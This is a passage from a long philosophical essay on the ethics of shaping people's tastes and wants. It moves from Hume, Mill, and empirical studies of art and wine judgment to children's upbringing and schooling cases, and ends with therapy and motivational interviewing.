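In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume questions the view that nobody can be wrong about taste. According to that view, a belief can fail to match the facts, but a feeling makes no claim about anything outside itself, so "all sentiment is right" and looking for real beauty is as pointless as looking for real sweetness. Hume agrees that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who perceives it, but he observes that people stop treating tastes as equal when the works differ greatly in quality. He thinks rating the minor poet John Ogilby as highly as Milton is as absurd as claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

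Hume argues that some qualities in things naturally please human beings, but many people are in no condition to notice them, just as a man with a fever can't judge flavours. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste the wine in a large cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

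According to Hume, a true judge of art has five marks:

- **Delicacy.** She notices small qualities even when they are mixed with others, as the kinsmen did.
- **Practice.** She has spent a lot of time with this kind of art, and goes back to a work before judging it.
- **Comparison.** She knows better and worse examples. Even a crude painting looks admirable to someone who has seen few others.
- **Freedom from prejudice.** She takes up the point of view of the audience the artist had in mind, and forgets whether she likes the artist.
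- **Good sense.** She can follow how the parts fit together and tell whether the work achieves its purpose.

Such people are rare, Hume says, and their joint verdict is the standard of taste.

This would be circular if we could recognise good judges only because they like good books, and good books only because good judges like them. Hume replies that whether someone has the five marks is a question of fact, open to argument like any other. He also treats lasting appeal as separate evidence of quality. Homer pleased Athens and Rome, and still pleased Paris and London two thousand years later. Fashion or authority can make a bad poet popular, but not for long. One of Hume's examples suggests that time can be slow to sort good writers from bad. He thought it as absurd to rank John Bunyan with Joseph Addison as to rank Ogilby with Milton, but today far more people read Bunyan than Addison.

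The story of the key shows that the kinsmen could taste things other people missed, but not that the others were wrong to enjoy the wine, or that they would have enjoyed it more if they had noticed the leather. Hume partly concedes this about food, saying that a very delicate palate can be a nuisance to a man and his friends. But he insists that a delicate taste for wit or beauty is always desirable, because it is the source of the finest pleasures people have.

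Hume doesn't expect all good judges to like the same things. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken at any age.

### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill argues that pleasures differ in quality as well as in length and strength. To compare two pleasures, he would ask people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, and not because they feel a duty to, it is the more desirable pleasure. If they would put up with more discontent to have it, and would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is of higher quality. So Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. If the fool disagrees, Mill says, it is because he knows only his own side of the question.

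Elsa, the jazz cult's convert, also knows both sides, since she remembers having no feeling for jazz, and she much prefers her present state. Mill could answer that he is ranking pleasures, and that jazz may be a fine one whoever introduced her to it. That is fair, but then we can't use his test to decide whether anyone was entitled to give her the taste.

A more general problem with Mill's witnesses is that they include only the people for whom the training worked. Suppose 100 people take a music appreciation class, and 40 come to love symphonies while 60 stay bored. Mill would ask only the 40, because the others have never felt the pleasure, and nearly all of the 40 would recommend the class. Somebody deciding whether to enrol also needs to know about the 60.

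Mill knew that many people who once enjoyed poetry go back to lower pleasures. He compared the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant that dies easily, and concluded that these people had lost the ability to enjoy poetry before they gave it up. This is no doubt true of some of them, but if Mill says it of all of them, nobody's preference for cards over poetry can ever be evidence against his view that poetry is the higher pleasure.

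### Why care what the judges enjoy?

In 2002 the philosopher Jerrold Levinson called attention to a question that Hume had left open. Suppose Tom is content with the sentimental ballads he loves, while every true judge would rather hear Schubert. Why should Tom, who isn't a true judge, care what the judges prefer?

Levinson's answer rests on a theory of artistic value that Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, summarises. A work's value is its capacity to give rewarding experiences to ideal critics, the modern term for true judges. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

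1. Some works have rewarded people for centuries and in many countries, so they probably have a great deal to offer.
2. People who can fully appreciate these masterpieces have shown that they are good at getting what art has to offer.
3. If these people prefer one work to another, that is evidence that it offers more.
4. Tom wants rewarding experiences too, so he has a reason to try what they prefer and to learn to enjoy it.

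This gives Tom a good reason to try Schubert. It is a weaker reason to persevere, because the critics' enjoyment is evidence about Tom only if he is like them. Some of the children who tried artichoke purée five or more times never came to like it. Tom would also have to give up evenings he now spends enjoying ballads, and the argument doesn't account for that loss.

A defender of Hume can say that Tom is more like the critics than he thinks. A post on Aesthetics for Birds, a philosophy blog, suggests that the principles behind a person's enjoyment of simple works also apply to more complex and subtle ones. Hume recommended showing a bad critic a principle at work in examples he already likes, and then in something he has dismissed. If Tom loves the way a singer delays the last note of a ballad, a teacher can play him a song in which Schubert does the same. If he notices the delay and enjoys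 it, he will have evidence about himself and won't have to rely on the critics. Hume adds that someone who still can't feel the beauty must conclude that the fault is his own. This advice is risky for the same reason that it is risky for Callard's music student always to blame herself for being bored.

Levinson later raised a worry of his own. If all ideal critics have the same preferences, then the closer people come to perfect taste, the more alike they become. He called a person's whole set of aesthetic preferences an "aesthetic personality", thought it worth having a distinctive one, and offered three ways in which ideal critics might still differ. Riggle criticises each of them:

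- **Ideal critics have different histories.** One of them may once have loved ballads and another marches. Riggle replies that this history caused a critic's preferences but isn't one of them.
- **They can choose freely among works of equal value.** Riggle doubts that wanting to see a Warhol today, when someone else wants a Motherwell, says much about who either person is.
- **They experience the same works differently.** Riggle points out that Levinson defined personality by preferences, not experiences. Critics who agree about thousands of works probably also agree about them for similar reasons.

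Riggle also questions whether the worry matters. A person can have a practical reason to believe something false even though truth is the aim of belief. Similarly, Tom might have a personal reason to keep his odd tastes even if perfect taste is the aesthetic ideal. The worry seems remote for anyone deciding whether to take lessons, and Hume's allowance for differences in age and temperament partly answers it.

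### Good pictures or familiar ones?

Hume's true judge has seen many pictures, and the test of time favours works that people have kept looking at. A sceptic can therefore say that the judge's verdicts and the test of time measure only the mere exposure effect.

Cutting (2003) tested whether exposure affects taste, using 66 pairs of Impressionist paintings. The two paintings in each pair were by the same artist and similar in date, style and subject. He and an assistant counted 4,232 reproductions of the paintings in 980 books from Cornell University's libraries. Adults preferred the more often reproduced painting in a pair about 57 per cent of the time, though the students among them said they recognised fewer than 3 per cent of the pictures. Having visited museums or taken an art history course made no difference. Children aged six to nine, who had seen little art, showed no such preference.

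Those figures fit the sceptic's view, but they also fit the view that publishers reproduce better paintings more often. To test between these views, Cutting showed students a dozen or so slides at the start of 21 lectures on perception, for about two seconds each and without comment. Over the term, the less reproduced painting of each pair appeared four times and the more reproduced one once. At the end, 116 students chose between the paintings in 51 pairs. They picked the more reproduced one 48 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent among earlier students who had not seen the slides. Cutting argued that people who were simply judging quality would not have changed their minds after a few glimpses.

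But all of those paintings were by respected artists. *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (Meskin, Phelan and colleagues, 2013) repeated the method with landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais and the American Thomas Kinkade, whose work one reviewer called a crime against aesthetics. More than 100 students at Leeds took part. One group saw some pictures once and others four or five times during classes, while a control group saw none, and both groups then rated all the pictures. The students who had seen Kinkade's paintings liked them less. The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* reports that students who had seen the Millais paintings liked them more, but the summary in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) claims only that liking for them did not fall.

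Hume would have expected this. He wrote that florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon palls. Meskin and colleagues proposed a rough test, by which art is bad if people like it less the more they see it. When choosing pictures for a later experiment, they considered the painter Armen Eloyan, whose work critics had described as deliberately bad. They came to like his paintings more as they looked at them, so they dropped him. Excluding him is consistent with their test, but if researchers leave out every bad painter whose work people come to like more, their experiments can't show that the test is wrong.

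Cutting replied to the Kinkade study in *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*. He pointed out that one bad artist cannot stand for all bad art, and that the experiment needed at least two bad and two good artists from the same period. But he readily accepted that exposure might work differently for good and bad art. He had never denied that quality matters, and had left it out only because he didn't know how to measure it.

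Cutting's nine-point shift is a serious problem for anyone who trusts their first preference between two similar Monets. It is a smaller problem for Hume, because his judges look attentively and compare, and neither experiment trained anyone to do that.

### What wine judges can taste

Wine tasting can come closer to Hume's test with the key, because an experimenter can know what is in the glass when the taster doesn't. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein et al., 2008) analyzes more than 6,000 blind ratings of 523 wines that cost from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. On average, people enjoyed the expensive wines slightly less, but there were signs that tasters with some training in wine enjoyed them more.

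Price is a poor measure of quality, so this result doesn't show that the trained tasters were right. They may have learned what expensive wine tastes like and come to enjoy it. But it shows that a novice who buys what trained people enjoy may spend more on wine that she likes less. This is a problem for Levinson's argument, unless the novice intends to get the training too.

The winemaker Robert Hodgson tested whether expert judges score the same wine consistently. At the California State Fair's wine competition from 2005 to 2008, he gave each panel 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year. Only about one in ten kept the three identical samples within a single medal group, and another one in ten sometimes rated the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

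In 2009 Hodgson compared the results of 13 American wine competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three of them, 47 per cent won a gold medal in at least one, but 84 per cent of those gold-winning wines won no award in another. He concluded that chance played a large part in which wines won gold.

Hume said that a judge needs a calm mind and a suitable time and place, and judges who taste 30 wines in a row are working in poor conditions. They might do better with three wines and a quiet afternoon. But the medals customers see come from competitions as they are actually run, and those medals are much less reliable than the judgments of Sancho's kinsmen in Hume's story.

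### Does expertise dull feeling?

Mill's test requires judges who can still feel the simpler pleasure, and Hume gives a reason to doubt that they can. He says that great inferiority "gives pain" to someone used to the best, so only a person familiar with better things would call a common ballad harsh. She knows that she used to enjoy ballads, but she may have to compare her enjoyment of Schubert with a faded memory of that pleasure.

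In *Emotionally Numb* (2021), Matthew Rocklage and colleagues studied how expertise affects emotional reactions to films, photography, wine and beer, with data from more than 700,000 consumers and 6 million observations. People with more expertise reacted less intensely. Individuals' reactions also weakened over time as they gained experience, so the difference wasn't only that calmer people become experts. The researchers traced the effect to the categories that experts learn to apply. Giving novices a set of categories made them feel less, and steering experts away from theirs brought the feeling back.

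Much of this evidence comes from the emotional strength of the words in online reviews, and reviewers may learn to use milder words without feeling less. Less intense emotion also need not mean less pleasure, since a wine expert may be quietly absorbed by a wine that a novice would drink without noticing. Even so, these results count against the idea that training only adds to what people enjoy. In Stigler and Becker's model, music capital always makes an hour of music more rewarding, but a trained listener may get more from a fugue and less from the radio.

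The recovery of feeling supports Mill, since it suggests that trained judges can sometimes set their training aside and compare both pleasures properly. A finding by the sociologists Richard Peterson and Roger Kern also supports him. They reported in 1996 that Americans who liked classical music and opera tended to enjoy more kinds of popular music than other people did. But the same finding also counts against Mill, because someone who spends one evening at the opera and the next listening to country music does not behave like a person who would refuse to give up the higher pleasure for any amount of the lower.

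### Taste and class

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave a less flattering explanation of why judges agree. In *Distinction* (1979) he used 1960s surveys of about 1,200 French people to show that tastes in music, painting, food and furniture followed social class and education. Teachers in higher education were far more likely than manual workers to choose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, and manual workers were more likely to choose *The Blue Danube*. Bourdieu argued that children of educated parents absorb the approved tastes at home and are rewarded for them at school. People then mistake this inherited taste for a natural gift, which makes class differences look deserved.

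If Bourdieu is right, the agreement of critics is much weaker evidence than Hume supposed. People who went to the same schools and visit the same galleries hardly judge independently, and they may be prejudiced without noticing it. The test of time is weaker evidence too, because educated people decided which books each generation of pupils would read. Mill's judges are also harder to believe when they say that no sense of obligation affects their preference, since someone whose social standing depends on preferring Bach has a motive to prefer him.

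Bourdieu's findings are compatible with the claim that training teaches people to perceive more. A surgeon's daughter may take up the cello because her parents think it refined, and still learn to hear a wrong note. If a taste for fine wine were only a badge of class, trained tasters would do no better than anyone else in blind tests. Goldstein's results suggest that training makes some difference, although Hodgson's show how unreliable even professional judges can be. A taste linked to class can also give real pleasure, just as most people really enjoy the favourite dishes they learned from their parents.

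His work does bear on how people teach. A teacher who tells a class that Bach is better than what their families listen to gives them a reason to be ashamed of home. She can teach them to follow a fugue without making that comparison.

### What a defender of cultivation may claim

A defender of cultivation can fairly say that training often lets people notice things they used to miss, and that some of these things give them pleasure they could not have had before. Hume thought that many people with only a faint sense of beauty can enjoy a fine passage once somebody points it out. This is easy to check, since a pupil can say whether she now hears the second voice in a fugue and enjoys it.

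It is harder to defend the claim that her new pleasure is worth more than her old one, or that she will be happier overall. Mill's witnesses are mostly people for whom the training worked, and some of them can no longer feel what they gave up. A music teacher can honestly tell Tom that he will probably hear more in Schubert after a year of lessons, but she should add that he may enjoy his ballads less.

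## What may parents and schools make children want?

Tom is an adult, so he can listen to his teacher's warning and turn down the lessons, but a six-year-old like Ruth can't turn down her upbringing. Her approval of it as an adult would not be enough to justify it, just as Elsa's approval is not enough to justify the cult. Parents and schools therefore need some justification other than the child's agreement.

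Ruth's parents make her share her sweets. Suppose they also make her learn to read, practise the violin for half an hour a day and go to worship with them every week, though she would rather play outside. Hardly anyone objects to the reading, a few people have doubts about the violin, and people disagree sharply about the worship.

### The right to an open future

In 1980 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults must keep certain choices available to them until they grow up. On his account, children can't yet exercise adult rights such as choosing a religion or a job, but other people can violate those rights in advance. Millum's *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* quotes Feinberg's example of a two-month-old baby who can't yet walk down the pavement. Somebody who cut off the baby's legs would already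 have violated its right to walk there. Feinberg called these rights "rights-in-trust", because adults must look after them until the child can use them.

His test case was *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1972. Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16. Three fathers in Green County, all from Amish communities that live apart from modern society, took their children out at 14 and 15, after the eighth grade, to learn farm and household work at home. A local court fined each father $5. The fathers argued that high school would teach their children worldly values and take them away from the community when they should be learning to live as Amish adults.

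The Supreme Court decided that the Constitution's protection of religious freedom exempted the Amish from compulsory schooling after eighth grade. It accepted that states have a strong interest in schooling, but it did not think one or two more years mattered enough to override the religion of a group that had supported itself for nearly three centuries. It added that few other religious groups could make such a convincing case.

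Justice William Douglas partly dissented because only one of the three teenagers, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she didn't want to go to high school. He wanted the courts to ask the other two, since an Amish child might hope to be a pianist or an astronaut. The majority replied that the state had prosecuted the parents, so the children's wishes were not at issue. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) presents the case as being about a 15-year-old, Barbara, who wasn't allowed to decide on her own education.

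Feinberg thought that an education fit for only one way of life makes the others practically impossible. An Amish child who leaves school at 14 will probably never become a doctor or an engineer. He conceded that two more years of school would do little to change this, and that the harm to the Amish community might outweigh the gain. But he thought that parents who withdraw a capable child from school violate her rights-in-trust, even if the law lets them.

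### Why no childhood keeps every option open

The philosopher Claudia Mills objected in *The Child's Right to an Open Future?* (2003) that no upbringing can keep all of a child's options open, as Feinberg seems to ask, because every choice parents make closes some. Most professional violinists start very young, so if Ruth's parents wait until she is old enough to choose the violin for herself, they have largely decided against it for her. They could give her a term each of violin, football and ballet, but then she would not find out what it is like to be absorbed in one thing for years. Similarly, a child who visits a church, a mosque and a synagogue learns something about each religion, but not what it is like to grow up in one.

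Millum gives an example that makes the demand to keep children's options open seem absurd. A sect admits only people whom it baptised as infants, and its leader offers to baptise Graeme's baby daughter for free. If Graeme refuses, she can never join. He has closed an option that adults are entitled to take up, yet few people would say that he has wronged her. Millum also rejects Feinberg's suggestion that parents should follow a child's natural bent, because a lazy child still benefits from exercise and a shy one from practising social skills.

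Most philosophers who cite Feinberg therefore make a weaker claim, that children should have a reasonable range of options and the skills to choose between them. Millum finds this plausible but points out that Feinberg's argument doesn't support it. That argument was appealing because it worked out what children are owed from the rights of adults, which most people agree on. If children are owed only some options, we need another way of deciding which ones. Millum later concluded in *No right to an open future* that there is no such separate right, and that the justified claims people make in its name rest on children's interests or on other rights.

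The least demanding version requires only that adults let children develop the ability to reason and decide for themselves. It rules out brainwashing a child until she can't think for herself, but it doesn't settle whether Ruth should have violin lessons.

Millum also argues that adults have no right that other people leave their preferences alone, so a child can't hold such a right in trust. Hypnotising a man without his consent to stop him wanting whisky is wrong because of the method, since it isn't wrong to put him off whisky by explaining the evidence that heavy drinking causes cancer. This seems right about adults, but an adult can walk away from a lecture, whereas Ruth can't leave home and her parents can decide which arguments she hears. Her parents should probably meet a higher standard in what they do to her than one adult must meet with another.

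### Should schools make children think for themselves?

One reply is that parents may pass on their values as long as school teaches children to examine them. The philosopher Eamonn Callan, in *Creating Citizens* (1997), argues that parents wrong a child if they raise her to be servile, so that she can't seriously consider any way of life but theirs. He thinks schools should at some stage have pupils engage sympathetically and critically with ways of life that conflict with their family's.

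Harry Brighouse, in *School Choice and Social Justice* (2000), wants schools to make such reflection possible without pressing pupils to do it. They should teach pupils how to spot a bad argument, what various religious and secular thinkers believe, and how those thinkers answer their critics. He compares this to Latin lessons, which teach the language but don't aim to make pupils use it in their lives. He stops there because he thinks some people live good lives without examining them much, and that a state that has to treat its citizens fairly shouldn't tell children that these lives are worse.

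The difference matters because a school that promotes autonomy is also creating a preference. It tries to make Ruth care about examining her life, though she may not care now and her parents may not want her to. Brighouse's version requires less of families who value obedience. In practice the two approaches may be hard to tell apart, since a girl who learns at school to spot bad arguments will probably notice them at worship too.

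Matthew Clayton makes a stricter demand of parents. The political philosopher John Rawls held that a state may coerce people only for reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Clayton argues in *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006) that parents should meet the same standard, because they also have great power over someone who can't leave. In his view, they must act for reasons that the child could accept when she grows up, whatever religion or philosophy she then holds. They may teach her to be fair, because everybody has reason to want that, but they may not enrol her in a religion or raise her to be an atheist. Even if she is later glad of her faith, as Ruth is, that isn't enough to justify enrolling her in it.

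Clayton's view is hard on parents who believe that worship is the most important thing in life, because they would have to keep their child out of it. In *Family Values* (2014), Brighouse and Adam Swift argue that parents and children both gain from a close relationship, which requires sharing things the parents care about. They think a father may take his daughter to church because he wants her company there, even though this will influence her, but they don't think he has a further right to make her a believer.

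William Galston goes further in defence of parents. In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002) he argues that raising children in line with one's deepest beliefs is part of living by them, and that a free society should protect this even for groups that don't prize independent thought. He adds that members must have a real chance to leave. The Amish are a good test of this condition because they baptise people only as young adults, and by most estimates more than four in five of their children choose to join. A defender of *Yoder* can call that consent, but a critic will answer that someone with eight years of schooling and an entirely Amish family has few other places to go.

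None of these philosophers discussed Ruth, but their views seem to imply the following answers about whether her parents may insist.

| Position | Reading | Violin | Worship |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many options as possible (Feinberg at his most demanding) | Yes | Unclear, because starting and not starting both close options | Probably not |
| A reasonable range of options | Yes | Yes, if she has time for other things | Yes, if she also learns enough to live outside the faith |
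| School should promote autonomy (Callan) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if school makes her consider other ways of life |
| School should make autonomy possible (Brighouse) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if school teaches her how to examine her faith |
| Reasons the grown child could accept (Clayton) | Yes | Depends on the parents' reasons | No |
| Parents' freedom (Galston) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she can leave |

Teaching Ruth to read is easy to justify because reading will help her in almost any life she might choose. It also gives her access to books that her parents dislike. The violin is harder to defend on these grounds, since most people live well without it. Her parents could say that it teaches concentration, or that she has to get past the scales to find out whether she loves playing. Ruth could accept these reasons as an adult even if she had given up the violin, but she might reasonably reject the claim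 that a life without serious music is second-rate. The amount of practice also matters, because half an hour a day leaves her time for friends and football, while six hours would not.

Worship differs from both because religions often teach what it means to leave them. Ruth can stop playing the violin at eighteen without thinking she has done something wicked. If her parents have taught her that people who leave the faith are damned, she may be unable to think calmly about leaving, even if she is formally free to do so.

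### What makes teaching indoctrination?

A parent who teaches Ruth that leaving is wicked may be indoctrinating her. Philosophers of education have argued since the 1960s about whether indoctrination is defined by the teacher's method, intention or subject matter, or by the result.

Method alone does not seem to distinguish indoctrination from acceptable teaching. Threats, ridicule and endless repetition are typical of indoctrination, but teachers also drill pupils in multiplication tables, and Ruth's father punishes her for not sharing. Few people would call either of these indoctrination.

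I. A. Snook's *Indoctrination and Education* (1972) defines indoctrination as teaching pupils with the intention that they believe something regardless of the evidence. An arithmetic teacher does not indoctrinate by this definition, because she would be glad for a pupil to check the tables with pebbles. The definition is less helpful with a teacher who grew up in a closed community and honestly thinks she is giving her pupils good evidence.

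Antony Flew thought that teaching counts as indoctrination only if the doctrine taught is false or not known to be true. That explains why people worry about indoctrination in religion and politics but not in arithmetic. But a teacher could present evolution, which is true, in a way that made her pupils afraid to question it.

The remaining possibility is to define indoctrination by its result, so that someone is indoctrinated if she can't give up a belief no matter what she hears. This definition best explains why indoctrination is bad. But the result depends partly on luck, because two sisters can sit through the same lessons and only one may lose the ability to doubt.

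It seems best to treat a closed mind as the harm, and a teacher's method and intention as signs that she is likely to cause it. The strongest signs are hiding the other side's best arguments and punishing questions. For a taste or a value, the equivalent of a closed mind is being unable to hear anything good about another way of living without fear or contempt. Years of practising scales rarely do that to anyone, but a violin teacher who sneers at pop music might.

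### Storybooks in Maryland

A recent American case shows how hard these signs are to apply. In the 2022–23 school year the school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, introduced storybooks with gay and transgender characters into English lessons for young children. In *Uncle Bobby's Wedding*, for example, a girl's favourite uncle marries his boyfriend. At first, schools told parents when teachers would use the books and let children miss those lessons. In March 2023 the board announced that it would end both practices. It said that schools couldn't cope with the number of requests to miss lessons and that other pupils might feel stigmatised when classmates left the room. A group of Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents sued.

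In *Mahmoud et al. v. Taylor et al.* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that the parents were likely to win and should have a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects them while the lawsuit continues. Until the appeals were over, the school board would have to notify these parents before using the books or similar ones, and excuse their children. The Court did not ban the books or give parents control of the curriculum, and it expressed no view on the books' educational value.

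Justice Samuel Alito based the decision on *Yoder*. He wrote that a government burdens parents' religious freedom when it makes their children attend lessons that pose "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs the parents want to pass on. The extent of the threat depends, among other things, on the children's age and whether the teaching is neutral. Alito thought that these books celebrated same-sex marriage instead of just mentioning that it exists, and that young children would accept the message because they trust their teachers. The board had also suggested that teachers reply "That comment is hurtful" to a pupil who objected that a character couldn't be a boy if he was born a girl. A policy that imposes such a burden needs a compelling justification, and the board's justification was weak because it already let children miss sex education.

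Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, answered that the books only exposed children to ideas, and that exposure to ideas had never counted as a violation of religious freedom. The board had told teachers that no child would have to change how she felt about gender or sexuality. If a pupil said that her religion forbids being gay, teachers could reply that not everyone believes this and that people can treat one another with respect anyway. Sotomayor thought *Yoder* was different because the law there forced Amish parents to send their teenagers away from the community, which their religion forbade.

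Both opinions rely on the teachers' guidance, which advised teachers both to "disrupt" children's either/or thinking and to respect their beliefs. A lesson could turn into indoctrination if the teacher followed the first piece of advice, but would be hard to object to if the teacher followed the second. The appeals court had ruled against the parents partly because nobody had shown how teachers were using the books. Alito replied that parents didn't have to wait for the harm to happen. That is reasonable in a lawsuit about a threatened right, but it means the decision is not evidence that the books changed any child's values.

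The ruling protects parents with religious objections but not those who object to a book on other grounds, and it barely addresses what the children themselves may want. At one public meeting, a pupil asked the board to let her opt out for religious reasons. According to a news report that the Court cites, a board member later wondered how much the girl was "parroting dogma" from her parents, much as the parents worried that children would repeat what their teachers told them.

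Uddin (2025), in *When inclusion becomes compulsion*, reads the decision as limited, and as not allowing anyone to remove gay and transgender people from public schools. The parties settled in February 2026. The agreement includes a $1.5 million payment, advance notice of what teachers will use, and opt-outs (WTOP News, *Montgomery County schools, parents reach settlement in suit over LGBTQ+ books in classes*, 2026). According to a report on the settlement by the Jewish News Syndicate (JNS), the parents' lawyers say a court will supervise the district's compliance.

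### Can a school trip create a taste?

Researchers have measured how far schools can change what children like in at least one less contentious subject, the arts. When Crystal Bridges, a museum of American art, opened in Arkansas in 2011, more schools applied for tours than it could take. Jay Greene, Brian Kisida and Daniel Bowen used a lottery to decide which groups went first, then compared pupils who had gone with those still waiting. *The Educational Value of Field Trips* (2014) describes the results.

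The tour lasted about an hour, and pupils usually looked at and discussed five paintings. A few weeks later the researchers surveyed nearly 11,000 pupils at 123 schools. Interest in art museums was about 0.08 standard deviations higher among those who had been on the tour, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The gains were larger among pupils from rural schools.

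Because children may tell a researcher what they think adults want to hear, the researchers also gave every pupil in both groups a coupon for free family entry to a special exhibition. Pupils who had been on the tour were 18 per cent more likely to use it than pupils who were still waiting to go. Return visits are better evidence of a new taste than questionnaire answers, but a child needs an adult to take her to a museum, so the tour may have worked partly by influencing parents who heard about it. The return visits also took place within months, so they don't refute Ateca-Amestoy's model, in which a one-off gift of theatre tickets has no long-run effect.

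A larger trial in Houston gave schools much more than an hour of arts education. Bowen and Kisida (2019) used a lottery to choose which of 42 schools would receive extra arts education through partnerships with local theatres, museums and artists. More than 10,000 pupils aged roughly eight to fourteen took part. In the chosen schools, the share of pupils who got into disciplinary trouble fell by 3.6 percentage points, writing scores rose by 0.13 standard deviations, and pupils' reported compassion for others rose by 0.08 standard deviations. These are good reasons to teach the arts, but they don't show that pupils acquired a taste for them. A pupil can behave better after a year of drama and never want to see another play. The nearest thing to a new taste appeared in the primary schools, where pupils became more inclined to use works of art to understand how other people feel.

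The museum tour is easy to defend on any of the views in the table, because it was compulsory for only an hour and afterwards the children and their families could choose whether to go back. Ruth's violin practice and weekly worship may last for ten years. Researchers can hardly assign children to a religion by lottery, so the limited evidence about such upbringings comes mostly from adults looking back on their own.

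## What may therapy change in a patient's wants?

Some adults want to be rid of something their upbringing left them with, such as a dread of sin or a habit of drinking to calm down. If they ask a therapist for help, the therapist tries to change what they want, with their agreement. Their agreement seems to make therapy easier to justify than Ruth's violin practice, though many people seek therapy when they are desperate and therefore badly placed to judge what a treatment will do to them.

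### What four treatments change

Exposure therapy brings people into contact with what they fear. Someone afraid of dogs might look at photographs, then stand near a dog on a lead, and finally stroke one, staying each time until she finds that nothing terrible happens. The psychologist Lars-Göran Öst reported in 1989 that 90 per cent of 20 patients with phobias were much better or fully recovered four years after a single session, which lasted about two hours on average. Such a patient may never like dogs, but she has learned that they rarely bite, and she no longer wants to cross the road when she sees one. Hardly anyone objects to this change, because it helps her do things she already wanted to do, such as walk in the park.

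Treatment for addiction more often tries to weaken a desire itself. The drug naltrexone makes drinking less rewarding, so the craving tends to fade. Other programmes pay patients for clean drug tests, much as Charness and Gneezy paid students to go to the gym. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who craves a drug and wishes he didn't. That wish is a meta-preference, and treatment helps him act on it. Many real patients are less decided, and *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a guide for American counsellors, treats their ambivalence as normal. The American psychologist William Miller devised motivational interviewing for such people. In this style of counselling, clients talk themselves into changing.

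Acceptance and commitment therapy asks patients to put up with unpleasant feelings and act on what they care about anyway. To find out what that is, a therapist may ask a man what he would like people to say at his funeral. If he hopes his daughter will remember him as a patient father, he may notice that he spends his evenings avoiding her. The therapist is supposed to leave the choice of values to him. But he may not have had a settled answer before he was asked, and a therapist who nods at "family" and looks puzzled at "money" could influence what he decides.

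### Do patients come to share their therapists' values?

In 1955 the American psychologist David Rosenthal had 12 patients sort statements about sex, aggression and authority before and after therapy, and compared their answers with their therapists'. Patients whom judges rated as most improved tended to move towards their therapists' moral values, while those who had not improved tended to move away. The study was small and had no untreated group, so its results are only suggestive.

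In a 1992 study, Timothy Kelly and Hans Strupp gave 36 pairs of patients and therapists a questionnaire about values. Patients whose values were moderately similar to their therapist's did best. *Values in Psychotherapy*, a 1996 review, also associates good results with values that are similar but not identical. Perhaps patients need enough in common with a therapist to trust her and enough difference to learn something. In an earlier review, Kelly had concluded that the link between patients adopting more of their therapist's values and getting better was clearest when therapists themselves rated the improvement. That is a reason to be suspicious of the link, since a therapist may see a patient who has come to agree with her as healthier.

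*Evaluation of a Salutogenetic Concept for Inpatient Psychosomatic Treatment*, a related and much larger German study, covers 7,259 hospital patients, who rated how far the clinic's declared values had been realised during their stay. Patients who gave higher ratings had lost more of their symptoms. However, the reported statistics imply that the ratings account for only about 2 per cent of the differences in symptom change, and patients who feel better probably rate the clinic more favourably. The study did not measure whether the patients' own values had changed.

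Some drift in patients' values seems likely, but the direct evidence is old and comes from small studies, and nobody has shown that the drift makes people better. The American psychologist Alan Tjeltveit argued in 1986 that a therapist who changes a client's moral, religious or political values may be doing something the client did not hire her to do. A drinker who comes to value sobriety has got what he came for, but he did not ask to lose his faith because his therapist finds it slightly embarrassing.

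### A counsellor who wants something

In motivational interviewing, the counsellor may openly want one result. Suppose a woman says that she ought to drink less but that wine is the only thing that relaxes her. The counsellor asks why she ought to drink less, repeats her reasons back and later summarises them, but does not ask her to say more about how relaxing wine is. Miller (2023), in *The evolution of motivational interviewing*, calls remarks like her first "change talk" and remarks like her second "sustain talk", and reports that the ratio between them is related to whether people go on to change.

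Miller and his co-founder, the psychologist Stephen Rollnick, deny that this is a trick. In *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not* (2009), they write that if a person has no motivation of her own to change, the method "cannot manufacture it". One of Miller's trials gives this some support, because it suggests that people can resist a counsellor who pushes too hard. The therapists followed a manual that required them to finish a single session by drawing up a plan for change, whether or not the client was ready. About two-thirds of the clients went along with this and almost completely gave up drugs over the following year. Among the rest, commitment rose during the session but fell back to zero when the planning began. They went on using drugs frequently, though half as often as before.

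But Miller's own explanation of why the method works makes the denial hard to accept in full. Miller (2012), in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, says that people who argue for a position on something that matters to them tend to move towards it, provided they don't feel coerced. If so, the talking may create some of the motivation that it appears to reveal. Black and Forsberg (2020), in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, argue that reinforcing any remark may influence behaviour, even if the remark doesn't reflect what the client deeply values, and that a client who hardly discusses the reasons against a choice may not deliberate properly. *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care* offers the reply that even skilled counsellors often fail, which suggests that the method needs something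 in the client to work on. But it acknowledges that these failures don't show that the successes involved no manipulation.

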